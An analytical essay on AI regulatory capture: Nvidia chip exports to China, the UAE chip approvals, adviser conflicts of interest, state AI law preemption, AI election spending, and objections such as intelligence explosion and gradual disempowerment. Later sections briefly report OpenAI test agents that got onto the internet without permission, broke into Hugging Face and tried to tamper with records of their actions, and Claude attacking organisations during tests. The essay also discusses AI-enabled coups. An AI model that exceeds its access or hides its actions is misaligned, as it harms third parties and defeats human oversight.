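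Two statutes raise further problems. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars any fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence. Kendler, a former export-control official now in private practice, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that this left the August deal on "murky" legal ground, even if it was a side deal outside the licensing process. The January tariff relies on Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security. The stated threat is American dependence on foreign chips, but the tariff does little to reduce it because it exempts nearly all the chips Americans use. Trump had also announced the revenue-sharing idea four months before the Commerce secretary reported the threat.

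The administration has a legal argument for using Section 232. The Supreme Court has said that the law authorises duties, unlike the emergency powers law behind the tariffs the Court struck down in February 2026, and judges have traditionally deferred to presidents who use Section 232. The ban on licence fees looks harder to get around, though the Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting the ban.

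The bigger obstacle is finding a plaintiff. Nvidia pays a quarter of the revenue from these sales and keeps the rest. If it won in court, the government could refuse the licences, and Nvidia would earn nothing from them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *My New Bulwark Article on Trump's Unconstitutional Export Tax* (2025) said early on that the policy was probably unconstitutional but unlikely to be challenged soon. Dong is more hopeful. She thinks cloud providers could sue because they may lose Chinese customers, and AI developers because the chips strengthen their Chinese competitors. California could sue too, since the charge reduces the Nvidia profits that it taxes. But many of those companies need Nvidia's chips and the government's goodwill, and they have seen what happened to Anthropic.

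### Who got the chips?

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence records, using a power in the 2018 act that allows disclosure in the national interest. It announced the release in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,868, about one in four, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

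Four of the approved buyers are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although some were added only after the department had cleared their licences. Tencent got approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, together 31% of the total. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low in every application. Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said Nvidia's applications named two firms he suspects are fronts for smugglers.

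In May, the records still listed shipments as approved but not sent. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly received 10,000 H200s each (Moon, 2026, *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*). An industry analyst told CNBC that sales were limited because Beijing had not authorised imports. For a time, the Chinese government may have limited these exports more than the American government did.

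Nvidia clearly benefited. It reported $2.4 billion of revenue in one quarter from the H200 and related chips in China. At 25% of the full price, the government's share would be up to $600 million. This money belongs to the Treasury, so the charge does not itself fit the definition of capture, but it gives the government a financial reason to approve more exports, even though the 2018 act directs it to restrict those that would significantly strengthen a foreign military. Trump has also said he considered taking a government stake in Nvidia, which would add to that incentive.

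The best evidence of private influence concerns the terms of sale. Teter testified that a senior Commerce official asked him to help work out the conditions under which Chinese companies could buy the chips. He sent a draft to prospective buyers and included their edits in a proposal for Washington (Evans, 2026, *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales*). He also knew of no checks Nvidia had made inside China on where the H200s had ended up. Regulators often consult companies about technical rules, but the buyers a security rule is meant to restrain don't usually edit a draft of it.

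Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, accuses Nvidia and Trump of trying to do something illegal, and has questioned the company's donation to Trump's White House ballroom (Shilov, 2026, *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*). No public evidence shows that the donation bought a licence. Nvidia replies that its shipments were legal, that the review took more than six months, and that it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The Commerce Department says that several agencies take part in licensing decisions.

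There is also a respectable policy argument for the sales. Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips have less reason to buy from Huawei, and the revenue helps pay for American research. Someone who believes that could approve the same licences without any private motive. The records show that the industry gained and helped write the terms. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture, they would also have to show that the industry's influence, rather than Trump's own view of trade with China, caused the change in policy, and they do not.

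### Would Congress or a court have stopped the sales?

A court ruling would probably have affected the charge more than the exports. If a judge had struck down the 25% charge, Trump might have refused further licences, but he could also have granted them for free.

Congress would more likely have reduced the number of chips exported to China. H.R. 6875, a House bill, would generally ban licences to export certain chips there unless both chambers pass a joint resolution approving them. This would reverse the current default, under which exports go ahead unless Congress passes a law to stop them, which the president can veto.

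Members of both parties now sound hostile to the sales. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, told Huang on 3 December, "That door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But Scott spoke after months of reports about smuggling. Members disagreed about the arrangement in early 2026, so a vote then might have approved some of the licences.

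Congress has at least made much of this public. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. At the same hearing, Huang disclosed that Trump had phoned him twice in the autumn, during Huang's brief absence as chief executive after reports of his relationship with a woman suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reports that Democrats on the tax committees have opened their own investigation.

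The White House did not claim executive privilege over Huang's testimony, though its lawyers sent him guidance urging "thoughtful consideration" of what he disclosed. Lawmakers who questioned him in private complained that he repeatedly could not recall important details.

The case for leaving chip exports to the executive rests on speed. Nvidia releases new generations of chips faster than Congress usually passes laws, and buyers quickly find ways around a fixed limit. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, through data centres in other countries. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The same executive discretion had let Trump allow H200 sales the previous winter. Congress could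 preserve the speed by letting the president tighten controls at once but requiring congressional approval to loosen them.

### Emirati chips and a family company

In May 2025 Trump visited the United Arab Emirates, and the two governments announced plans for a huge AI data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati AI company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirati national security adviser and a brother of the country's president.

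In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed, four days before Trump's 2025 inauguration, to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. The investment is under renewed scrutiny because of its timing and the chip approvals that followed, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026).

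Senate Democrats allege that the UAE received a series of favourable decisions after it invested in World Liberty Financial (IANS, *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy*, 2026). Trump says he knows "nothing" about the company (Basis Desk, *Trump Defends World Liberty Financial Stake, Denies Role*, 2026). The White House says his children manage his business interests, and World Liberty denies any connection between the investment and chips.

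The order of events shows an opportunity for a trade but doesn't prove that one took place. The UAE had wanted these chips for years, and the Biden administration had already let Microsoft send some there. American officials of both parties have also wanted to keep Emirati companies away from Huawei. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, got permission for the same number of chips at the same time as G42 and had no reported stake in World Liberty. That suggests such a stake was not necessary for approval, although the comparison is imperfect because the Trump family's company also has property deals connected with Saudi Arabia.

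Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules hardly apply here. The main criminal statute has exempted the president and vice president since long before Trump took office. The Constitution forbids federal officials to accept payments from a foreign state without Congress's consent, but lawyers dispute whether that covers a purchase of shares in a family business, and the parties signed this deal before Trump's second term began. In his first term, lawsuits over foreign spending at his hotels lasted for years, and the Supreme Court dismissed them as moot after he left office.

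A working congressional check might therefore have changed what the public knew more than what the UAE received. If Trump had needed the consent of Congress to keep the investment, members would have learned about it before the Commerce Department approved the chips, and he might have had to give up either the investment or the decision on the chips. The UAE would probably have received some chips anyway, perhaps fewer and under closer supervision.

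### Investors who set policy

The conflict-of-interest statute covers the president's advisers. An official commits a crime if he takes a substantial part in a particular matter that affects his own finances or those of his spouse or minor children. The official who appointed him can waive the ban after finding that the financial interest is too small to be likely to affect his work, so a president's staff can decide whether an adviser has a conflict.

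David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 and kept ties to his investment firm, Craft Ventures. The White House counsel granted him one waiver for cryptocurrency and another for AI. According to the waivers, he and his firm had sold or were selling many holdings, including stakes in several large AI companies, and the remaining holdings were a small part of his wealth.

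In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still held, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks dismissed the article as a "nothing burger", and his spokeswoman said he had followed the rules and that government service had cost him money. The waivers and holdings are well documented. It is less clear that he chose policies because of them, since he favoured light regulation of technology before he entered government.

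The size of a holding relative to a person's wealth can also mislead. An adviser worth $500 million who had $5 million in AI start-ups would have only 1% of his fortune in them, but he would gain $5 million if a new rule doubled their value.

An independent ethics office would probably have demanded that Sacks sell more of his investments, or kept him out of some decisions. Trump had dismissed the director of the Office of Government Ethics in February 2025, but even a director safe from dismissal could only have advised on the waivers, because the law leaves the decision to the appointing official. The policy might not have changed much, since Trump and Vance also wanted fewer rules for AI, but a stricter check would have affected who profited from it and how far the public could trust it.

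The statute also doesn't cover adult children. Lutnick, whose department licenses AI chips, gave up his financial firm, Cantor Fitzgerald, and his adult sons now run it. This complies with the statute, but many people care as much about their adult children's wealth as about their own.

### The order against state AI laws

Congress has passed little law on AI, so states have written their own. California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York has passed a similar law. Colorado wrote broader rules against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. AI companies asked Congress to override such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's main budget bill, and an attempt to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill failed later that year.

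On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. An executive order tells federal agencies what to do and cannot cancel a state law by itself. This one used indirect methods:

- It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- It told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considers onerous, and to withhold some broadband money from states that have them.
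- It asked the federal communications and trade commissions to look for existing powers that might override state rules.
- It told Sacks and the White House science adviser to draft a national law for Congress, which would leave states free to protect children, among other exceptions.

Large developers would gain the most from such a change, because the California and New York laws apply mainly to them. Small companies that sell AI tools in many states could also save on legal advice. The industry's lobbying for a federal override and Sacks's role are both documented. Critics allege that the order rewarded donors and friends in the industry. The White House replies that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies while Chinese companies face only one set.

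The argument for a national rule is stronger than many critics allow. A developer usually offers the same model in Ohio as in California, so a strict Californian law can affect what people in Ohio use, even though they can't vote for California's legislators. A start-up with ten employees also cannot easily track the laws of fifty states. Congress has set national standards for other products that cross state lines, but those standards replaced state rules with federal ones. If a court struck down California's law now, nothing equivalent would replace it.

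The legal results are hard to interpret. In April 2026 Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's law, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The legislature replaced the law with a narrower one the next month, so the case produced no ruling on the original. The lawsuit may have sped up the replacement, but legislators had already postponed the law once, and the governor had had doubts about it since he signed it. In March the White House had sent Congress its proposals for a national framework.

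The Senate's refusal to pass the moratorium is the clearest case of a check making a difference. If the Senate had passed it, state AI laws would have faced a federal barrier for ten years. Instead, California's law took effect in January 2026, and the administration has to persuade judges or legislators to remove each law it dislikes. The threat to broadband money could let it avoid that step. A governor with many rural voters might veto an AI bill to protect the grant, and no judge would review the bargain. A state that challenged the threat in court would have a reasonable chance of winning, because courts have long held that states must have clear notice of the conditions on federal money.

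### Money for the next Congress

Companies on both sides of this dispute have tried to influence who sits in Congress. They mostly use super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, which favours light national regulation of AI, said it raised $125 million in 2025 and began 2026 with about $70 million. Its main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. Filings also show that the Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. Meta prepared to spend about $65 million on state elections through its own committees.

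On the other side, Public First Action supports candidates who want more safeguards on AI. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, less than a sixth of what Leading the Future said it raised in 2025. Anthropic has commercial interests too, since rules it already follows could burden its competitors. Sacks has accused it of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, which the company denies.

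Early primaries give little sign that this money reliably decides elections. In North Carolina, a committee linked to Public First Action spent about $1.6 million to support Representative Valerie Foushee, who won by less than one percentage point, a margin so small that many things could have decided the race. Among Leading the Future's preferred candidates in Illinois, Melissa Bean won her primary and Jesse Jackson Jr. lost his. Committees also tend to back likely winners, so even a long list of victories would not show that the money caused them.

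The spending may have more effect on people already in office. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law and then ran for Congress. Some of the ads attacked his past work for the data company Palantir rather than his views on AI. A state legislator who saw them might decide that introducing an AI bill is not worth the trouble, and election results would not show that effect.

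Stronger oversight would probably have changed little here, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the government may not limit independent political spending by companies. Such spending is lawful even in a healthy democracy. It also complicates the case for relying on Congress to check the executive, because companies that want favourable decisions from the president can help elect the legislators who review those decisions.

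## What are the strongest objections to the argument?

AI companies can lawfully spend millions on elections even where the courts work well, so a critic may doubt that the rule of law does much to prevent capture. Other critics accept that institutions matter today but think advanced AI will either overwhelm them or spread too slowly and widely for anyone to capture.

### Capture flourishes under the rule of law

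In *The Code of Capital* (2019), the legal scholar Katharina Pistor argues that law plays a large part in concentrating wealth. Lawyers take an asset such as land, a debt or an invention, and use property, contract, trust and company law to give its owner claims that last a long time and outrank other people's. Courts then enforce those claims, so on this view good courts make a fortune safer. An owner who dislikes one country's law can often choose another's.

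Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a regulator asks to see the training data of a model that screens job applicants. The developer replies that the data are a trade secret, and an honest judge agrees because the statute protects such data. Every institution has done its job, but nobody outside the company can find out why the model rejects certain people.

Companies can also influence the statute itself. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts held in January and February 2024. Fifteen of the interviews covered agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers worry about. For example, a company might host a workshop for officials on AI-generated images and leave police use of its models off the programme. Thirteen interviews covered direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners. Most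 of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, which is what many commentators mean by regulatory capture.

Most of those experts did not think American AI policy was already captured. But they spoke before Trump's second term, and before anyone was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in the United States or the EU.

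Later studies have looked for evidence of influence, with mixed results. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 articles published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three global AI summits. They found 249 cases that matched their patterns of corporate capture. The most common were rhetoric, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and violations or contentious readings of existing law. But a company that says a rule would stifle innovation may be right, and officials may ignore the company anyway, so the count is better evidence of how hard the industry tries to influence regulation than of how often it succeeds.

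Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 public comments that US agencies received on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. This counts against one form of capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, but a company that wanted special treatment would probably ask for it in private.

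The EU has relatively strong courts and the most ambitious AI law in the world, and its record is also mixed. In 2023, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered were with industry, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. The law that followed relies heavily on companies to regulate themselves, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out. Among high-risk systems, only those for biometric identification need an assessment by an outside body, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), and by early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had named both of their national authorities. (They had until August of that year.)

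In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the high-risk uses. Stand-alone systems now have until December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and systems built into products have until August 2028. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the official reason was to give companies the technical standards and guidelines before the requirements applied. That reason is sensible, but the delay also means that people rejected by a biased hiring system will wait longer for protection.

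Even so, the industry did not get everything it wanted. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when it decided the standards were ready. The Council and the Parliament refused and set fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They also banned AI for making sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the same law expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

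The AI Office has had its main enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, and it may soon use them. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. For now the Commission says it has "only sent requests for information". The Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales. An investigation would show that lobbying had not disabled the regulator, though a fine that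 survived an appeal would be much better evidence.

Stronger regulators can also create problems. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rush to regulate AI may make capture by dominant companies more likely. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that a central regulator could fall under the influence of other groups, such as lawyers or universities that want protection from AI.

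Capture of the rules can happen where courts work, but that does not refute the weak version of the claim, that weaker institutions make capture more likely. Pistor's argument is harder to answer because it suggests that strong courts could help companies. A judge who protects a developer's secrets from a regulator would also protect the developer from a president who wanted to seize its model. Where the law favours companies, strong courts may therefore reduce capture by rulers but increase capture by firms, and nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI.

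### Advanced AI would defeat healthy checks too

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, told 80,000 Hours that today's checks on power evolved over centuries to work at human speed. She worries that a small group with a vast AI workforce could get around all of them. If that happened, a president's dismissal of some inspectors general a few years earlier would hardly matter.

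Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, explain how such an advantage might arise. AI systems already do a growing share of AI research. Better systems could speed up that research, which would produce still better systems, and so on. The paper's 22 authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1, because new ideas then become harder to find faster than the AI workforce improves. Estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast about 18 months after AI had completely taken over the research. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited and that a shortage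 of computing power for experiments could prevent this acceleration.

Courts would struggle to keep up if AI progress became ten times faster. Anthropic waited 200 days for the D.C. Circuit to rule on its exclusion from military systems. With that speedup, the same wait would cover about five and a half years of AI progress at today's rate.

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Scott Veitch reaches an equally bleak conclusion for a different reason. He thinks the law cannot classify the actions of autonomous AI as legal or illegal, because an AI system is not a legal person and does not respond to penalties. But a court can make a dog's owner pay for a bite without deciding what the dog intended, and it could treat most developers and users of AI in a similar way. The Commission, for example, sent its questions about the break-ins to the developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Veitch's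 argument works better for AI agents that run on blockchains, control their own funds and have no identifiable owner, but if nobody controls such an agent, it has not been captured by narrow interests.

Hadshar herself gives part of the best reply to her worry. A head of state who wants military AI that obeys him personally needs AI companies that won't join forces to stop him and a government whose institutions have already weakened, but not an intelligence explosion or even one AI company far ahead of the others. Hadshar says a lot depends on how strong a country's institutions are at that point.

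Institutions also affect how well a country prepares for faster AI progress. Chan and colleagues want governments to require AI companies to report how much of their research AI does, because companies could automate most of it without outsiders noticing. They argue that governments must prepare before an intelligence explosion, since ordinary policymaking would be too slow during one. A legislature that cannot get a clear and honest answer from a company in 2026 is unlikely to be ready.

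The objection is therefore strongest after a sudden acceleration that leaves one company or government far ahead. In that case, the strong version of the claim would be false. Before then, or if rivals keep up, the condition of institutions could still matter a great deal.

Hadshar is less sure that good institutions would be enough even if change came slowly. She estimates that oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue, compared with 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea, so Norway's institutions may never have been fully tested.

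### AI may be what weakens institutions

If governments neglect people whose taxes they no longer need, as the intelligence-curse essays predict, AI could itself weaken institutions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people keep the economy and the state working in their interests both through deliberate choices, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and simply by being needed. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of the economy for over a century.

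AI that did most of the work would remove this second source of influence and weaken the first, since a strike achieves little when the employer has no human staff. The losses could also reinforce each other without anyone planning a coup. A company that replaced its workers with AI would have more money for lobbying and could use it to defeat a tax meant to support those workers. Competitors would have to copy the company or lose business.

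This account reverses cause and effect in the main claim. Dependence on AI would weaken courts and parliaments, and restoring their legal powers would do little about that dependence. The outcome also might not be capture. Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power could pass to AI systems themselves, in which case no person or company would necessarily gain.

AI did not cause the recent declines in the rule of law by making people unnecessary. Turkey removed thousands of judges, and Hungary left its secret services without independent control, long before AI could replace much of the workforce. Trump dismissed the inspectors general while the government still depended on human taxpayers.

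In future, causation could easily run in both directions. Suppose that every 10-point fall in the strength of a country's checks adds 5 points of capture, and that every 10 points of capture weakens the checks by another 4. An initial 10-point fall then adds 5 points of capture, which weakens the checks by 2 more points, which adds another point of capture, and so on. In total, the checks fall by 12.5 points and capture rises by 6.25, compared with 5 without the feedback. So in this example, the effect that Kulveit and colleagues describe makes the initial decline more harmful. That effect would refute the weak version of the claim only if weaker checks did nothing to increase capture.

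People can also lose economic importance and keep political influence. Pensioners have mostly stopped working, but they vote in large numbers and politicians court them. When Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar's interviewer, made a similar point, Hadshar answered that most people do not live in democracies and that AI might change what voters value. That warning is fair, but it is also a reason to care about the condition of elections.

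There may be time to act. Qureshi suggested that AI could automate office jobs well before manual ones, and Hadshar agreed that some workers might gain bargaining power before they lost it. They could use that time to demand stronger institutions if they still had elections and unions.

### China restrains its companies without independent courts

China's government has sometimes treated its technology companies more harshly than any democracy has. In November 2020 it halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was to start. The following April, after an investigation of less than four months, it fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market power. Rules that took effect in 2022 require platforms to let users turn off algorithmic recommendations and to protect delivery riders whose routes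 and deadlines are set by algorithms.

Independent judges played no part in this. Someone who mainly fears that a few AI companies will become too powerful might reasonably conclude that a determined ruling party does more good than a court that takes years to hear an appeal.

But the same officials control what AI systems may output. Under rules from 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values", and many must undergo a security assessment. Chinese chatbots commonly refuse to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. This benefits the party's leaders and denies the public accurate information about its own government. It fits the definition of capture, because a faction controls how companies build an AI system and what people can use it for. The police contracts for facial recognition, which tended to follow protests, suggest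 that the party's control extends to government use of AI.

The party would reply that it represents the whole public and that censorship prevents disorder. No Chinese court, free newspaper or competitive election can test either claim. In the Ant case, regulators had good reasons to worry about the company, which arranged huge numbers of consumer loans while banks carried most of the risk. But its founder, Jack Ma, had also criticised regulators in a speech less than two weeks before the decision, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason influenced it. In Anthropic's dispute with the US government, by contrast, Judge Lin could examine the officials' memo, compare it with their public posts and rule against them.

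Party control also tends to be erratic. In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Zhang describes how Chinese regulators swing between leniency and sudden crackdowns on technology companies. *Algorithmic A-Legality* predicts that even the strictest authoritarian governments will lose control of AI, because they want the economic growth it could bring.

China therefore shows that a government can restrain AI companies without an independent judiciary, at least for a time. But this mostly replaces capture by companies with capture by the ruling party, which nobody can restrain.

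### Checks slow down a government that must act fast

Some dangers from AI could develop within hours. In the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had given about 1,200 AI agents separate tasks in a cybersecurity test. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to tamper with records of their actions. If more capable agents were copying themselves from one data centre to another, a government might have to shut the data centres down that night, without waiting for a committee hearing.

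Competition between states could create similar pressure. If a hostile government were about to build AI that could disable other countries' nuclear weapons, a president delayed six months by lawsuits might be unable to defend the country, including its courts. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or surpasses human abilities.

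AI companies stand to gain from this argument. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed said companies regularly tell policymakers to avoid regulation so that the United States can win an arms race with China. That is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but it does not make the argument false.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, answer the most extreme version of this objection. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, but argue that a system that could defeat foreign armies would also give the people who controlled it enormous power at home. Racing would make this worse because the project would have to proceed quickly and in secret, so a democracy could win the race and still lose the political system it was trying to protect.

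Katzke and Futerman also think racing is less inevitable than it looks. Suppose each of two states gets a payoff of 4 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 3 if it races alone and 0 if it alone holds back. If *q* is the chance that the other state holds back, then the average payoff is 4*q* for holding back and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) for racing, so holding back is better when *q* is above two thirds. Each state would therefore hold back if it trusted the other enough, and inspections could help build that trust. If the payoff for racing alone were 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the other state did, and trust would not help.

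Their answer does not address ordinary competition. A government that wants to adopt AI in its navy faster than China does may have a good reason to simplify procurement, even if nobody is close to building superintelligence. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, warn that a state can be too weak as well as too strong. They borrow the term "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to describe the space between a state that society cannot control and one that cannot govern. AI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction, for example by giving the police total surveillance or by giving private groups more power than the police.

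However, many checks cause little delay. An inspector general usually examines a programme after it has started, and the US privacy board cannot block a surveillance system, so the Trump administration gained very little speed by removing these watchdogs. Court orders that suspend a policy can cause significant delay, but judges can act quickly in an emergency, and legislatures can let officials act first and justify their actions soon afterwards.

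Delay is therefore a real drawback of some checks, and a government facing an emergency may be right to accept more risk of capture in order to act faster. This objection concerns how much protection is worth the delay, and is no evidence that the protection is useless.

### AI will spread too slowly and widely

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. They argue that adoption is slow because organisations must change how they work, as factory owners had to before they benefited much from electricity. Slow adoption would give courts and legislatures time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue against restricting advanced AI to a few trusted developers, because that would concentrate power. They would rather let the technology spread and make society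 more resilient to misuse.

They have taken account of AI's very rapid progress since then. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, they describe AI as transformative and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they still expect people and organisations to determine how soon AI's effects arrive, and they note that AI is much better at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones. Running a government secretly and well for one's own benefit is an open-ended task.

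There is good evidence that adoption can be slow. Bullock and colleagues describe a government tax department that tried an AI system for detecting fraudulent companies. Inspectors confirmed that some companies it identified did not exist, but the department responded late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the system's results.

Someone trying to capture AI may not need it to be widely adopted, though. A president who wants to monitor opponents needs AI in one intelligence agency, not in hospitals or accounting firms. A plotter might need to automate only a small part of an army, since small forces have carried out successful coups. Hadshar thinks armies may adopt AI slowly for years and then very quickly in a crisis, with little experience in checking it for hidden loyalties.

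Adoption has also been uneven. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The companies that build AI may be using it far more intensively than the courts and legislatures that ought to supervise them. In that case, slow adoption would weaken courts and legislatures more than it would weaken the companies.

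Even if everyone had access to the same model, some could run far more copies of it than others. A newspaper might afford 20 copies of an AI investigator, while the ministry it is investigating runs 20,000 copies to prepare its defence. Hadshar expects AI to make it much easier to convert money into labour, which would favour whoever can pay for the most computing power. Wide access would still help, since 20 AI investigators are better than none and a government could not easily switch them all off.

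Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that AI will improve faster than it changes most organisations. The slower change makes a sudden, complete takeover less likely and gives institutions more time. But the extra time helps only if someone uses it, and the November essay itself calls for institutional reform.

### Which objections refute the claim?

| Objection | Weak version: decline makes capture more likely | Strong version: AI multiplies the harm |
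|---|---|---|
| Healthy countries suffer capture too | Narrows it, since the case is weaker for firms than for rulers | Compatible |
| Advanced AI would defeat healthy checks | Compatible until AI becomes that powerful | Would refute it if one group got far ahead |
| AI weakens institutions | Compatible, unless causation runs only one way | Compatible, and feedback could add to the harm |
| China restrains its companies without independent courts | Narrows it, since courts are not the only restraint on firms | Compatible |
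| Checks are too slow | Compatible, since it concerns the cost of checks | Compatible |
| AI will spread slowly and widely | Compatible | Would refute it if power stayed widely spread |

On present evidence, none of the six objections refutes the weak version of the argument, at least for capture by rulers. The argument is less secure for capture by firms, because companies have considerable influence even in countries with strong courts, and China has at times controlled its companies despite having weak courts.

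Two objections could refute the strong version of the argument, but they depend on opposite predictions. The first is that a single group will gain such a large lead that even good courts cannot stop it. The second is that so many people will have capable AI that no group will gain much of a lead. The strong version is most likely to be true between these extremes, if a few governments and companies are well ahead of everyone else but courts can still stop them.

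## Can AI design, contracts or new oversight replace weakened checks?

If courts and watchdogs no longer stop officials from misusing AI, the AI might refuse, its maker might forbid the misuse, or outsiders might discover it and object. But all of these safeguards need someone to enforce them. Contracts with AI companies have already proved unreliable, since Anthropic's two limits did not last in its dealings with the US military.

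### Law-following AI

Law-following AI refuses instructions that would break the law, whoever gives them. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would get its boss into trouble. They want governments to use only AI agents that rigorously follow core parts of constitutional and criminal law, at least in sensitive roles.

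One of their examples concerns a prisoner who needs daily medicine to protect his eyesight. After he insults a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. The prisoner's sight is permanently damaged, but he can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. Now suppose an AI system runs the prison and forges the same note, which a law-following system would not do. The prisoner cannot sue the system because it is not a legal person, or the state because it is immune, and the medical staff honestly believed the note.

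The argument for designing AI to follow the law is stronger for governments than for companies, because courts can often make a company pay for the harm its AI does. Government officials have legal immunities, employers who cover their damages and sometimes the hope of a pardon, but they still fear prison and disgrace, which an AI system does not. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that few of the more than forty scholars at the workshop, held in Cambridge in August 2025, disputed that liability would deter government AI less than it deters government employees.

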